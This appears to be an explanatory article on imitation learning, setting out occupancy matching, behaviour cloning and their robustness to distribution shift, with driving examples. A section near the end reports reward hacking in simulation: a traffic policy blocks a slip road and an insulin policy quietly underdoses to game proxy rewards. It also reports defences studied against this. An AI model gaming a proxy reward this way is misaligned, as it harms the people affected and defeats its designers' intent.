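# Occupancy matching and policy-effect matching in imitation learning, and how each holds up under distribution shift

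## What an imitator copies and the shifts it meets

In imitation learning, a machine-learning system learns a task from recordings of an expert doing it. Much of the attraction is that nobody has to define a score for performance, because driving a car well is easier than defining good driving in numbers. Roboticists use it for arms and vehicles, and language-model developers use it when they train a model on text written by people or a larger model. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, uses supervised learning to predict the expert's next action, while other methods compare the learner's behaviour as a whole with the expert's. Both can work well under the conditions of the recordings, but they can fail in different ways when those conditions change, which the learner's mistakes can cause on their own.

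### A car that has to stay in its lane

A small robot car has to keep to its lane. The *state* is everything about the situation that matters for what happens next: the car's distance from the lane centre, its heading, its speed and the shape of the road ahead. The *action* is the steering command. The *dynamics* are the rule, usually partly random, that turns a state and an action into the next state, so they include the effects of tyres, wind and steering lag. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, or after each history if the car keeps its past camera frames. One run produces a *trajectory*, the ordered list of states and actions, and the *horizon*, T, is the number of steps in the run. A thirty-second drive at ten decisions a second has T = 300.

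The expert is a human driver and the demonstrations are n recorded drives. The task has some reward, perhaps one point for every step inside the lane markings, but the learner never receives it. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) defines the *imitation gap* as the expert's expected total reward minus the learner's. If the human averages 299 points out of 300 and the learner 240, the gap is 59. Because the reward is hidden, no training method can minimise the gap directly. The designer has to pick something else for the learner to copy that should also close the gap.

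*Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) compares three steering policies trained at comma.ai, the company behind the driver-assistance software openpilot. One learned *off-policy*, meaning only from recorded human driving. The other two learned *on-policy*, from states that the policy itself reached in simulators built from such recordings. Each policy started slightly off position in 24 simulated scenarios and passed if the car settled where a human driver would. The off-policy version passed 5 of the 24, and both on-policy versions passed all of them. Yet the off-policy version had the lowest error in its predicted path on held-out recordings (0.361, against 0.369 and 0.394), so choosing by prediction error would have selected the policy that did worst in the simulated tests.

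### Two ways to describe what a policy does

The *occupancy measure* of a policy is how often it visits each state-action pair, pooled over time and over runs, with the order discarded. With t running from 1 to T:

ρ_π(s, a) = (1/T) · Σₜ Pr(sₜ = s and aₜ = a)

A sample from the occupancy distribution is the state and action at one of the T steps, picked at random, in a single run of the car. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) calls this distribution the policy's statistical "footprint". Many papers use a discounted version in which later steps count for less. *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching* (2019) points out that states far into a run then contribute little to the objective. With a typical discount factor of 0.99, step 300 of the drive has about a twentieth of the weight of step 1. Some methods also drop the actions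 and match only the states, which is a weaker target. The survey *Learning from Observation* (2025) warns that matching states alone does not in general produce expert-like behaviour.

The *sequence law* keeps the order. It is the probability distribution over whole trajectories that a policy produces in a given environment, and Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, write it as a product:

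Pr_π(trajectory) = p₀(s₁) · Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) · P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Here p₀ is the distribution of starting states and P is the dynamics. A car that spends the first half of the drive left of centre and the second half right of it can have the same position counts as a car that weaves the whole way, but the distribution over whole trajectories distinguishes them. The number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with T, so Ke and colleagues compare average state-action frequencies instead.

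The learner determines only one factor in the product, π, and the environment supplies the other two. So the occupancy measure and the sequence law depend on the environment as well as the policy, and both can change while the policy stays the same.

Two measures of the distance between distributions p and q are common. *Total variation* is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|, and ranges from 0 to 1. The *KL divergence*, KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)), is the log-ratio of the two probabilities, averaged under p.

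The KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. Suppose the human spends 95% of steps near the lane centre and 5% near the left edge, while the learner spends 80% near the centre, 10% near the left edge and 10% on the hard shoulder. The total variation distance is 0.15, and KL(expert‖learner) is about 0.13. KL(learner‖expert) is infinite because the learner sometimes drives on the shoulder and the human never does.

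### The two families of objective

*Occupancy matching* trains the learner to bring its occupancy measure close to the expert's. The best-known method is generative adversarial imitation learning, which rewards the learner for behaviour that a classifier cannot distinguish from the expert's. Because the objective depends on which states the learner visits, the standard methods need to run the learner in the environment or a simulator, though they do not need an expert to query during training. Offline variants try to estimate these visits from recorded transitions instead.

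*Policy-effect matching* trains the learner so that its choice at each point has the same effect on what follows as the expert's choice would. It is an umbrella term, not an established one, for several targets that researchers mostly study separately.

An imitator can copy the expert's action distribution in each state. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) compares the objectives of the main algorithms. Behaviour cloning compares the learner's action probabilities with the expert's, averaged over the states the expert visited, so its objective doesn't depend on which states the learner reaches. The adversarial methods in the paper also push the learner towards the expert's distribution of states. DAgger, an interactive method in which the expert labels states the learner has reached, compares actions in the same way as behaviour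 cloning but changes the states it averages over.

An imitator can also match action values. An action's value is the total reward expected after taking it in a given state and then following some policy for the rest of the run. If passing a pothole on the left and passing it on the right lead to equally good drives, a learner that matches values can take either side, whichever one the human usually took. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, describe such learners as matching the expert's return without matching its state visits. This contrasts clearly with occupancy matching, but the boundary between the two families is less tidy. Viano and colleagues define value-based imitation broadly enough to include generative adversarial imitation learning, because it learns a reward in the process of learning a policy. Swamy and colleagues instead distinguish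 matching per-step rewards, which is sensitive to differences in the states visited, from matching action values. Their distinction is more useful for comparing the two families here.

The stability of the resulting path is a third target, and it comes from control theory. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, separate the learner's error on the expert's own states from the distance between the two paths once the learner is driving. Whether a small error of the first sort stays small in the second depends on how the car responds to disturbances. Under the condition they use, incremental stability, any two runs of the same system satisfy

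gap at step t ≤ C · λᵗ⁻¹ · (gap at the start) + C · Σₖ λᵗ⁻¹⁻ᵏ · (difference in disturbance at step k)

for some constant C ≥ 1 and some λ between 0 and 1, with k running over the earlier steps. The effect of every push fades. With C = 1 and λ = ½, two undisturbed runs that start 40 cm apart are at most 5 cm apart three steps later.

A learner can copy the expert's actions closely and still lack this property. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) reports tests on robot-manipulation policies trained only on demonstrations. At one setting of the test, only 3 to 88 sampled moments per task counted as confidently stable, while hundreds did not. The paper's explanation, which seems right, is that the demonstrations contain little about how to recover after a deviation.

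### What can shift

*Distribution shift* means that the conditions of use differ from the conditions that produced the training data. Much of the imitation literature uses the term *covariate shift*, which refers to the narrower case where the inputs change but the correct response to each input stays the same.

The first kind of shift, *self-induced shift*, comes from the learner. The road, car and weather match the demonstrations, but the learner's own errors lead it into states the expert rarely or never visited. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of braking. A human driver who is braking now was almost always braking a moment ago, so a model with access to its previous action learns to repeat it. This works very well on recorded data. On the road, one mistaken touch of the brake becomes an input to the next decision, so the model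 brakes again, and the car stays stopped when the human would have driven on. Testing on held-out recordings doesn't reveal the problem, because they too contain only inputs that the human's choices produced. Self-induced shift is the most likely explanation for comma.ai's result of 5 out of 24.

In *environment shift*, something outside the learner changes between demonstration and use. Four such changes are worth separating because they cause different problems.

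A change in starting states is, in theory, the mildest shift. The car begins somewhere no demonstration began, and the expert's rule is still correct there, but the demonstrations may not cover the part of the rule that applies. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) proposes a test of this shift. Its demonstrations start within 0.25 m and 3° of the ideal pose, and the test would start the car with up to twelve times the sideways offset and ten times the heading error. The car would pass if it returned to within 0.5 m and 5° in under five seconds, without a collision, and stayed there for one second. The paper reports that the policy has recovered from large deviations, but only as a qualitative observation.

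An appearance shift, such as night, rain or a new camera, changes the images but not the road. The right steering command at each position stays the same, but the evidence about position changes. A layout shift introduces new bends, junctions or lane widths, where the car needs behaviour that the expert may never have needed to demonstrate.

Shifts in dynamics are the difficult case. If the steering responds more slowly than it did for the human, the human's commands take effect too late, even when copied perfectly. Copying actions more accurately does not help and could make things worse. Goff and colleagues prepare for this shift by varying steering delay and wind in the simulated vehicle during training.

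Real tests usually mix these shifts. The comma.ai scenarios combined small starting offsets with a simulator that none of the three policies had trained in, so appearance also shifted. All three faced the same change in appearance, so the difference in their scores probably comes from practice on their own states.

The demonstrations can also be skewed before training begins. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) considers recordings in which every action is the expert's but the states do not appear in the proportions in which the expert visited them, for instance because cameras in different rooms record at different rates. It treats this separately from changed dynamics and from noisy experts. The skew is a particular problem for occupancy matching, because a learner that reproduces the recorded proportions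 will not match the expert's.

### Practising in the new conditions, or arriving with a frozen policy

The problem an environment shift poses depends on whether it comes before or after training ends. During training, the learner can still practise in the changed environment, or a good simulation of it, and update its policy. After that, it has to use the policy it already has.

*Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, November 2026), a driving study, includes both cases. It tested openpilot's driving model in a simulator that renders reconstructed real streets. A scene scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or leaves its route, and otherwise scores up to 1 for progress. Four planners from other groups, run with their weights unchanged, scored zero in at least half of the 433 scenes. The shipped openpilot model also scored zero in at least half. It averaged 0.377 before retraining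 and 0.907 after.

Only part of that rise came from practice. The shipped model had no input for a route, and adding one and training on logs of human driving had already brought the score to 0.766. Five rounds of practice in the simulator, most of them with a map-based teacher correcting the steering, then added 0.142. Some hand-written rules for speed and braking also raised the scores both before and after practice. Without those rules, the same practice added 0.319.

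Gao and colleagues then froze the policy and ran it in a second simulator, HUGSIM, where it scored 0.460. This was well above the shipped model's 0.182, so part of the gain carried over. But the policy lost its very large lead over WA-JEPA, a planner that had never trained in the first simulator and had scored only 0.331 there. In HUGSIM, where neither had trained, WA-JEPA scored 0.461.

*Learning When to Stop* (2026) studies one intermediate case, where the learner has expert demonstrations from the old environment and recordings without expert actions from the new one. The resulting policy is allowed to stop and decline to act.

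Timing matters when comparing the two families because occupancy matching happens only during training. While the learner practises, the objective compares the states it visits with the expert's and can push it back towards them. This comparison ends once the policy is frozen. The deployed policy is a mapping from states to actions, as in behaviour cloning, and nothing in it measures or corrects its occupancy.

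### The usual claim about robustness

Papers on imitation learning often say in passing that matching distributions is the more robust approach. *SR-Reward* (Azad, Padar and colleagues, 2025) makes the typical claim that distribution-matching methods are "more robust to distribution shifts" than behaviour cloning. It explains that these methods match the distribution of states as well as actions, which helps keep the policy near the states in the demonstrations.

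This argument is plausible for self-induced shift. A car that drifts onto the shoulder during training has an occupancy measure clearly different from the human's, so the occupancy-matching objective penalises the drift, while behaviour cloning's objective would not. Swamy and colleagues make a related formal argument that matching rewards is harder than matching action values but carries stronger guarantees.

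The argument for occupancy matching does not obviously extend to environment shift. Staying near the demonstrated states helps only if those states are still reachable and still good, and a narrower lane or slower steering can make either condition false. Matching also requires recordings that show the true proportions of time the expert spends in each state, and enough remaining training time. The term "distribution shifts" covers all of these cases, so evidence that occupancy matching handles one does not show that it handles the others.

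## When matching occupancy and matching sequences are the same thing

Occupancy matching and behaviour cloning are equivalent when the learner copies the expert perfectly. If the environment stays the same and the learner has exactly the expert's action probabilities in every situation the expert meets, it also has the expert's occupancy measure and distribution over sequences. The two targets differ when the copy is imperfect, the expert relies on memory, or the environment changes.

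### From single actions to whole sequences

Let E stand for the expert and L for the learner. Their sequence laws share the starting distribution and the dynamics, so these cancel in the ratio and only the action probabilities remain:

log [Pr_E(trajectory) / Pr_L(trajectory)] = Σₜ log [π_E(aₜ | sₜ) / π_L(aₜ | sₜ)]

Averaging over the expert's runs turns the left side into the KL divergence between the sequence laws. Each term on the right becomes a KL divergence between two action distributions, averaged over the states the expert occupies at step t:

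KL(Pr_E ‖ Pr_L) = Σₜ E_expert [ KL(π_E(· | sₜ) ‖ π_L(· | sₜ)) ]

This is the chain rule for KL divergence. It also holds for policies with memory if the history up to step t replaces the state.

Behaviour cloning usually maximises the log-probability of the recorded actions. With unlimited data this is the same as minimising the right-hand side, because the two objectives differ only by the entropy of the expert's choices, which training cannot change. So a loss computed one recorded decision at a time also measures how far apart the two sequence distributions are, without using any of the learner's states. To reach a state that the expert never visits, the learner must first take an action the expert would not take, in a state the expert does visit. The loss counts that error but nothing the learner does afterwards. A low loss therefore means that the learner rarely leaves the states the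 expert visits, but the results may still be disastrous when it does.

Small divergences per decision add up over a long run. If the average KL divergence per decision is 0.001 and the drive has 300 steps, the divergence between the sequence laws is 0.3. Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation by √(KL/2), which is about 0.39 here, so the probability of any event, such as leaving the road, could differ between human and learner by up to 0.39.

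Reversing the order of the two laws to get KL(Pr_L ‖ Pr_E) gives the same kind of sum, but over the learner's states. To calculate it, we need to run the learner and know the expert's action probabilities in the states the learner reaches. Recordings alone do not contain those probabilities.

### From sequences to occupancy

The occupancy measure is a *marginal* of the sequence law, meaning it keeps part of the information and sums over the rest. Each Pr(sₜ = s and aₜ = a) in its definition is the total probability of the trajectories that have state s and action a at step t. Two policies with the same sequence law therefore have the same occupancy measure.

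Near-matches carry over too. Picking one step at random and throwing away the rest of the run cannot make the expert and learner easier to tell apart, so

TV(ρ_E, ρ_L) ≤ TV(Pr_E, Pr_L)

where TV is total variation, and the same inequality holds for KL divergence. Together with the chain rule, this means that behaviour cloning does control which states the learner visits, although only indirectly.

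The occupancy measure determines the expected total of any reward that adds up step by step. That total is T · Σ ρ(s, a) R(s, a), so if the reward per step lies between 0 and 1, the imitation gap is at most T · TV(ρ_E, ρ_L). Over 300 steps, a lane-keeping car whose occupancy measure is within 0.02 of the human's in total variation loses at most 6 points out of 300, whatever the hidden per-step reward is. The guarantee doesn't cover a rule about order, such as a penalty for swerving twice within ten seconds, unless the state includes the time since the last swerve.

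### From occupancy back to the policy

The converse needs a policy without memory, one whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. Such a policy chooses action a on a fraction π(a | s) of its visits to s, so ρ(s, a) is π(a | s) times the total frequency of s. Dividing recovers the policy:

π(a | s) = ρ(s, a) / Σ_b ρ(s, b)

where b runs over all the actions. If a driver spends 4% of steps at the left edge steering right and 1% at the left edge steering straight, the driver steers right on 80% of the steps spent there.

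Two memoryless policies with the same occupancy measure therefore agree in every state they visit, so in the same environment they produce the same distribution over sequences. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022) prove the recovery step in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, in a very general setting that includes continuous states and actions. The formula gives 0/0 in states that are never visited, so the occupancy measure does not determine the policy there. This is one reason the correspondence can fail when the environment changes. A policy that depends on the step number counts as having memory unless the state includes the step number.

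The correspondence is exact only when the occupancy measures match exactly. For memoryless policies, the general bound is

TV(Pr_E, Pr_L) ≤ 2T · TV(ρ_E, ρ_L)

and the factor of T reflects a real weakness. Suppose the car passes one bollard in each 300-step drive. The human always passes on the left, the learner passes on the right half the time, and the two routes rejoin by the next step. The sequence laws are 0.5 apart in total variation, because half of the learner's drives contain something the human never does. The occupancy measures are only about 0.0017 apart, because the difference affects one step in 300. If passing on the right costs a single point, the smaller number is a fair measure of the harm. It is a poor measure of how faithfully the learner copies the human's decision at the bollard.

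### Experts with memory

When the expert's policy uses memory, a learner can match its occupancy perfectly and still produce very different action sequences. For example, suppose an environment has one state, two actions (A and B), and four steps. The expert flips a fair coin at the start to choose an action and repeats it, so every run is AAAA or BBBB. The learner flips a fair coin at every step.

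The expert and the learner both use A and B equally often, so their occupancy measures are identical. Adding the clock to the state does not distinguish them, because both choose A with probability one half at each step. But the expert never switches, while the learner avoids switching with probability only 1/8. The other 14 of the learner's 16 equally likely sequences never come from the expert, so the total variation between the sequence laws is 7/8. By the chain rule, KL(Pr_E ‖ Pr_L) is a sum of one term per step. The first term is zero, and each of the other three is log 2, because the expert's action is certain given the history while the learner chooses each action with probability one half. The total is log 8, about 2.08.

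Laroche and colleagues show that this is a general pattern. For any policy with memory that has occupancy measure ρ, the memoryless policy that chooses action a in state s with probability ρ(s, a) / Σ_b ρ(s, b) has the same occupancy measure. The theorem requires a technical condition on the occupancy measure, which always holds when the discount factor is below 1. For runs of a fixed length, the theorem applies if the state includes the step number.

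Laroche and colleagues give an example with one action that repeats the current state and another that ends the run. It could describe a driver at a stop sign who waits for exactly three steps and then goes. Without discounting, the memoryless counterpart waits with probability 3/4 and goes with probability 1/4 at every step. It also waits for three steps on average, but it goes without waiting in a quarter of runs and waits for exactly three steps in only about one run in ten. They also prove that the memoryless policy can always produce any run the expert can, so the problem is that it produces other runs as well.

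A behaviour cloner with access to only the current state gets the highest likelihood by using the expert's average action frequencies in each state, which are the same ratio as before. With unlimited data and no other restriction on the policy, it learns exactly the memoryless policy that matches the expert's occupancy, so it loses the result of the coin flip just as an occupancy matcher does.

A cloner with access to the history can learn to repeat the previous action and so reproduce the expert's distribution over action sequences. An objective that compares only states and actions cannot distinguish the expert from the policy that flips a coin at every step, because both get a perfect score. The remedy is to put the missing information into the state, for example by treating all the text so far as the state of a language model. But this can make a driving policy worse. The braking car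 of Spencer and colleagues stayed stopped because it had access to its own past actions.

### Matching the spread of outcomes

Whether the lost memory matters depends on what the learner will be used for. If each A in the coin example earns one point, the expert scores 0 or 4 with equal probability, while the learner scores between 1 and 3 in seven runs out of eight. Both average 2 points because their occupancy measures are equal, but an investor or a passenger might care a great deal about the difference in spread.

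Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, have the learner match the expert's whole distribution of total reward, so that it also copies the expert's attitude to risk. They measure the mismatch by the Wasserstein distance, the area between the two cumulative probability curves. This distance is 1.25 points in the coin example. They also construct a three-step task, with a reward of at most 1 per step, in which every memoryless policy is at least 0.5 away from an expert with memory.

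A policy doesn't need full memory to match the expert's distribution of total reward. Lazzati and Metelli prove that it can match this distribution exactly if it depends on the current state, the step number and the reward collected so far, and chooses each action as often as the expert does on average in that situation. In the coin example, the running score after the first step shows how the coin fell, so this policy repeats the first action and fully recovers the expert's behaviour.

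If every possible history leads to a different running score, keeping track of the score is equivalent to keeping track of the whole history. Lazzati and Metelli therefore round each reward to a multiple of a small number θ, which adds an error of at most Tθ, or 0.1 points with ten steps and θ = 0.01. Their first algorithm, RS-BC, counts the expert's actions for each combination of state, step and rounded score. Their second, RS-KT, also uses a known model of the dynamics and needs far fewer demonstrations.

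The choice of distance matters because total variation treats a total of 3.99 as completely different from 4, whereas the Wasserstein distance treats them as close. Lazzati and Metelli construct a worst case with S states and T steps in which (S − 1)ᵀ⁻¹ − 1 recordings still leave an expected total variation error of at least 0.18, even if the learner knows the reward and the dynamics. With 11 states and seven steps, that is 999,999 recordings.

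As a matching target, the distribution of total reward usually lies between occupancy and the sequence law, at a point that depends on the reward. If every trajectory has a different total, matching the distribution of totals is equivalent to matching the sequence law, but if the reward is always zero, every policy matches. Both main algorithms require the expert's reward to be known, a requirement that imitation learning is normally meant to avoid. Lazzati and Metelli also treat the case of an unknown reward, but only with known dynamics and a small, finite set of states and actions.

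### Likelihood and inverse reinforcement learning

*Inverse reinforcement learning*, the basis of generative adversarial imitation learning, looks quite different from behaviour cloning because it infers a reward that would explain the demonstrations and then uses the best policy for that reward. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows that one standard version has the same objective as maximum likelihood when data are unlimited.

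In this version a policy's score is its expected total reward plus β times the entropy, or randomness, of its actions, with β above zero. The bonus makes the best policy for each reward R unique. With finitely many actions, it is

π_R(a | s) = exp[(Q(s, a) − V(s)) / β]

where V(s) is the best achievable score from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) is the reward for action a plus the expected V of the next state. Both depend on the step number as well, which the notation leaves out.

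The *min-max* method picks the reward R under which the expert looks least suboptimal, meaning the R with the smallest difference between J*(R), the best achievable score, and the average reward along the recorded runs. The demonstrations affect this choice only through that average, which depends only on the recorded occupancy. The likelihood method instead picks the R whose best policy gives the recorded actions the highest probability. This is behaviour cloning restricted to policies that are optimal for some reward in the chosen class.

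The link between the two comes from rearranging the formula for π_R. At each step, −β log π_R(aₜ | sₜ) equals V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ, aₜ). Writing Q as the reward plus the expected next value and adding up the steps makes most of the V terms cancel in neighbouring pairs, which leaves

−β Σₜ log π_R(aₜ | sₜ) = [J*(R) − Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ)] + Σₜ δₜ

The left side is β times the likelihood loss on one run, and the square bracket is the min-max loss. The remaining term, δₜ, measures luck as the value of the state that followed step t minus the average value of the states that could have followed. An extra term, δ₀, does the same for the starting state.

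With unlimited data, good and bad luck cancel on average, so the two losses differ only by the factor β. Minimising either loss minimises KL(Pr_E ‖ Pr_L) over the same class of policies, so both methods choose the same policies, even if the class does not contain the expert.

With finite data, the luck cancels exactly only if the dynamics and the starting state are deterministic. Suppose gusts of wind push the car left and right equally often on average, but pushed it left in seven of ten recordings. The recorded occupancy then includes more time on the left than the driver's steering accounts for. The min-max method compares expected occupancy with this recorded occupancy, so it tends to infer a reward that favours the left. The likelihood method scores only the steering command at each recorded position, so it does not use the gusts as evidence about the reward.

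That seems to favour likelihood, but likelihood can be harder to optimise. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the min-max problem is convex, so training can't get stuck in a false minimum, while the luck term makes the likelihood problem non-convex in general. They leave open whether any method can be both statistically optimal and computationally practical under random dynamics.

A second part of their theorem starts from policies instead of rewards. For any class of policies with bounded log-probabilities, the possible rewards are defined as β log π(a | s) for each policy π in the class. Every V is then zero, so the luck term vanishes and the min-max method gives the same answer as ordinary behaviour cloning, even on finite data. Behaviour cloning is therefore a special case of inverse reinforcement learning, with an unusual class of rewards.

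It is therefore more useful to distinguish the methods by what the designer can describe simply. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour suggest inverse reinforcement learning when a few numbers describe the expert's reward but the resulting policy is complicated, and behaviour cloning in the opposite case. Their theorem also assumes that the learner can find the optimal policy for each reward, which requires access to the environment and perfect optimisation. Adversarial imitation with neural networks meets this assumption only approximately, so differences seen in practice do not contradict the theorem. But because the ideal objectives are equivalent, any advantage these methods have in the original environment must come from the policy class, the finite data or the optimisation.

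### Penalising actions or penalising occupancy

Research on *reward hacking* gives a practical test of the two kinds of distance. A policy hacks its reward when it scores well on the proxy reward its designers wrote down but badly on the reward they intended. A common defence penalises the policy for differing from a trusted base policy, in either its action distributions or its occupancy measure.

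*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. The true goal is short journeys, and the proxy is average speed. Under ordinary driving, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys. A policy trained only on average speed learns to block the slip road, so traffic on the motorway flows freely while the cars waiting to join never move.

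By the chain rule, the KL divergence between action distributions, summed over the learner's own runs, equals KL(Pr_L ‖ Pr_base). This is at least as large as the KL divergence between the occupancy measures, so a strong enough action penalty restricts occupancy. But a tiny difference in every action can add up to a large difference in how often the policy visits each state.

Laidlaw and colleagues construct an example with a good state and a bad state, where the policy can never leave the bad one. At each step in the good state, the base policy has a 1% chance of moving to the bad state, and the new policy has a 2% chance. Their action distributions in the good state differ by only 0.01 in total variation. Yet in runs that start in one of these two states, the discounted share of time in the good state falls from 50% to about 33% with a discount factor of 0.99. The proxy ranks the bad state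 above the good one, so the change looks like an improvement.

They use this construction to prove that almost no action penalty can guarantee that a higher penalised score means a higher true reward. The proof first fixes the form and strength of the penalty, then chooses an environment with a long enough horizon for the guarantee to fail. A designer who knows the environment could strengthen the penalty, but a stronger penalty also blocks useful changes.

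For occupancy they do obtain a guarantee, using the χ² divergence, χ²(p‖q) = Σ (p − q)² / q. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and true rewards over the base policy's states and actions. If the new policy visits only state-action pairs that the base policy also visits, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²(ρ_new ‖ ρ_base))]

with each gain in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. For a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 0.4 and a χ² divergence of 0.25, the true gain is at least 0.125. The bound can also be useless: Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which a better policy exists but no policy makes the right-hand side positive.

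They tested the penalties in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and insulin dosing, and in a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes. Both penalties use the χ² divergence. The table gives the median true reward (higher is better) over five training runs, with each method at its best penalty strength.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | Action penalty | State-action occupancy penalty | Trained on true reward |
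|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The insulin task shows the clearest benefit. The proxy includes the cost of insulin, so a policy trained with the action penalty learns to give slightly less at each step. Each dose looks normal, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. In the traffic task, by contrast, the action penalty already achieves most of the improvement. Penalising only the states visited gave −2.18 there, hardly better than the base policy, although in the pandemic task it did better than penalising states and actions together.

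These results support occupancy as a measure of closeness over long runs, but they do not directly compare imitation learners. The proxy reward pushes the policy towards whatever the penalty misses, and an ordinary imitator is not trained on such a reward. Choosing the best penalty strength also required the true reward, which a designer would not normally have.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the two penalties are equal when each run has a single decision. With many steps, the KL versions are still equal up to a constant factor if the environment is deterministic and only one sequence of actions leads to each state. Each state then has only one possible history, so pooling the steps loses no information.

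The occupancy penalty also has a practical drawback. Action divergences can be calculated directly from the two policies' probabilities, but the ratio of occupancy measures has to be estimated, usually with a discriminator. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) found in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that the original method still visited state-action pairs that the base policy never reached, where its guarantee does not apply. They attribute this to too few training updates for the discriminator. Training it longer greatly reduced those visits and improved the worst-case results.

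Liu and colleagues also changed the objective so that the policy maximises its return under the worst true reward consistent with the assumed correlation, which raised worst-case returns further. In the pandemic and insulin tasks, however, their discriminator detected no unfamiliar state-action pairs for any policy, and they could not rule out that it had missed them.

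## How occupancy matching works

Occupancy matching deals with the hidden reward by matching the expert on many possible rewards at once. If the learner and the expert have the same average reward per step under every reward function in some set, and the true reward belongs to that set, the imitation gap is zero. Swamy and colleagues call these averages reward moments. The algorithms differ mainly in which set they use and how they determine which states the learner visits.

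### From a few features to every reward

The early methods used small sets. The designer picks some features, which are numbers computed from the state and action, such as the car's distance from the lane centre, and assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of them. With wᵢ for the weight of feature i and f̄ᵢ for its average over an occupancy measure,

imitation gap = T · Σᵢ wᵢ · (f̄ᵢ of the expert − f̄ᵢ of the learner)

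The learner doesn't know the weights, but it can match the averages. Abbeel and Ng's method (2004) allows any weights whose squares sum to at most 1. The largest possible gap is then T times the Euclidean distance between the two lists of averages, and the learner minimises that distance. Syed and Schapire's method (2007) requires non-negative weights that sum to 1, which suits a designer who knows that more of each feature is better. Their learner minimises its largest shortfall on any feature. If its average is higher than the expert's on every feature, it beats the expert, whereas exact occupancy matching can only equal the expert.

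Feature matching fails when the features leave out something important. Suppose the only feature is distance from the lane centre, and the human always drives 20 cm from it. A learner that is centred on 90% of steps and 2 m off on the other 10% matches the human's average distance exactly. If the lane markings are 1.5 m from the centre, this learner is out of its lane for 30 of the 300 steps and loses 30 points.

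Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, remove the restriction by allowing every function of state and action as a possible reward R. Rewritten in terms of rewards (they use costs), their problem is

min over policies, max over R: Σ [ρ_E(s, a) − ρ_L(s, a)] · R(s, a) − ψ(R) − λH(π)

The maximisation finds the reward under which the learner falls furthest short of the expert, and the minimisation changes the policy to reduce that shortfall. H is the policy's entropy, λ is its weight, and ψ is a reward penalty that the designer chooses. Inverse reinforcement learning normally finds R first and then trains a policy on it. Ho and Ermon prove that the order makes no difference, because the problem is convex when its variable is the occupancy measure instead of the policy.

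The maximisation depends on the policy only through the difference between the two occupancy measures. Its result is the *convex conjugate* of ψ,

ψ*(x) = max over R of [Σ x(s, a) · R(s, a) − ψ(R)]

so the learner minimises ψ*(ρ_E − ρ_L) − λH(π). Each penalty on rewards therefore produces its own measure of mismatch between occupancies. A penalty of zero for weighted sums of the chosen features, and infinity for everything else, gives back feature matching. A penalty of zero for every reward forces an exact match, since any difference at all would allow an unlimited shortfall. That sounds ideal, but most state-action pairs never appear in a finite set of recordings, and an exact match would forbid all of them. Ho and Ermon choose a penalty between these extremes that depends on the expert's data, and the resulting mismatch is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, up to a constant.

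The theorem also lets us interpret the rewards inferred by inverse reinforcement learning as the Lagrange multipliers for the constraints ρ_L(s, a) = ρ_E(s, a). Classic algorithms solve a full reinforcement learning problem after each adjustment to these multipliers. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) needs less computation because it alternates small updates to the reward and the policy.

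### The training loop

GAIL's reward comes from a discriminator. Let D(s, a) be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a pair came from the expert, given equal numbers of pairs from expert and learner. (Ho and Ermon use the opposite label, so their D is 1 − D here.) Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record the pairs it visits.
2. Adjust the discriminator to raise D on the expert's pairs and lower it on the learner's.
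3. Give each of the learner's pairs the reward −log(1 − D(s, a)).
4. Update the policy by reinforcement learning on these rewards.

Occupancy matching differs from copying one action at a time in its last step, the policy update. The update credits each action with the rewards of all later steps, so a steering command that looks human still scores badly if it takes the car onto the hard shoulder.

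With unlimited data, the best discriminator is D = ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_L). The table breaks down by state and action the earlier example in which the learner spends a tenth of its time on the shoulder.

| State and action | Human | Learner | D | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, straight | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Left edge, steer right | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 1.10 |
| Left edge, straight | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
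| Shoulder, straight | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

For steering right at the left edge, D = 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.02) = 2/3, and the reward is −log(1/3), or about 1.10. Driving straight there gives a reward near zero, so the update makes the learner steer right more often at that edge.

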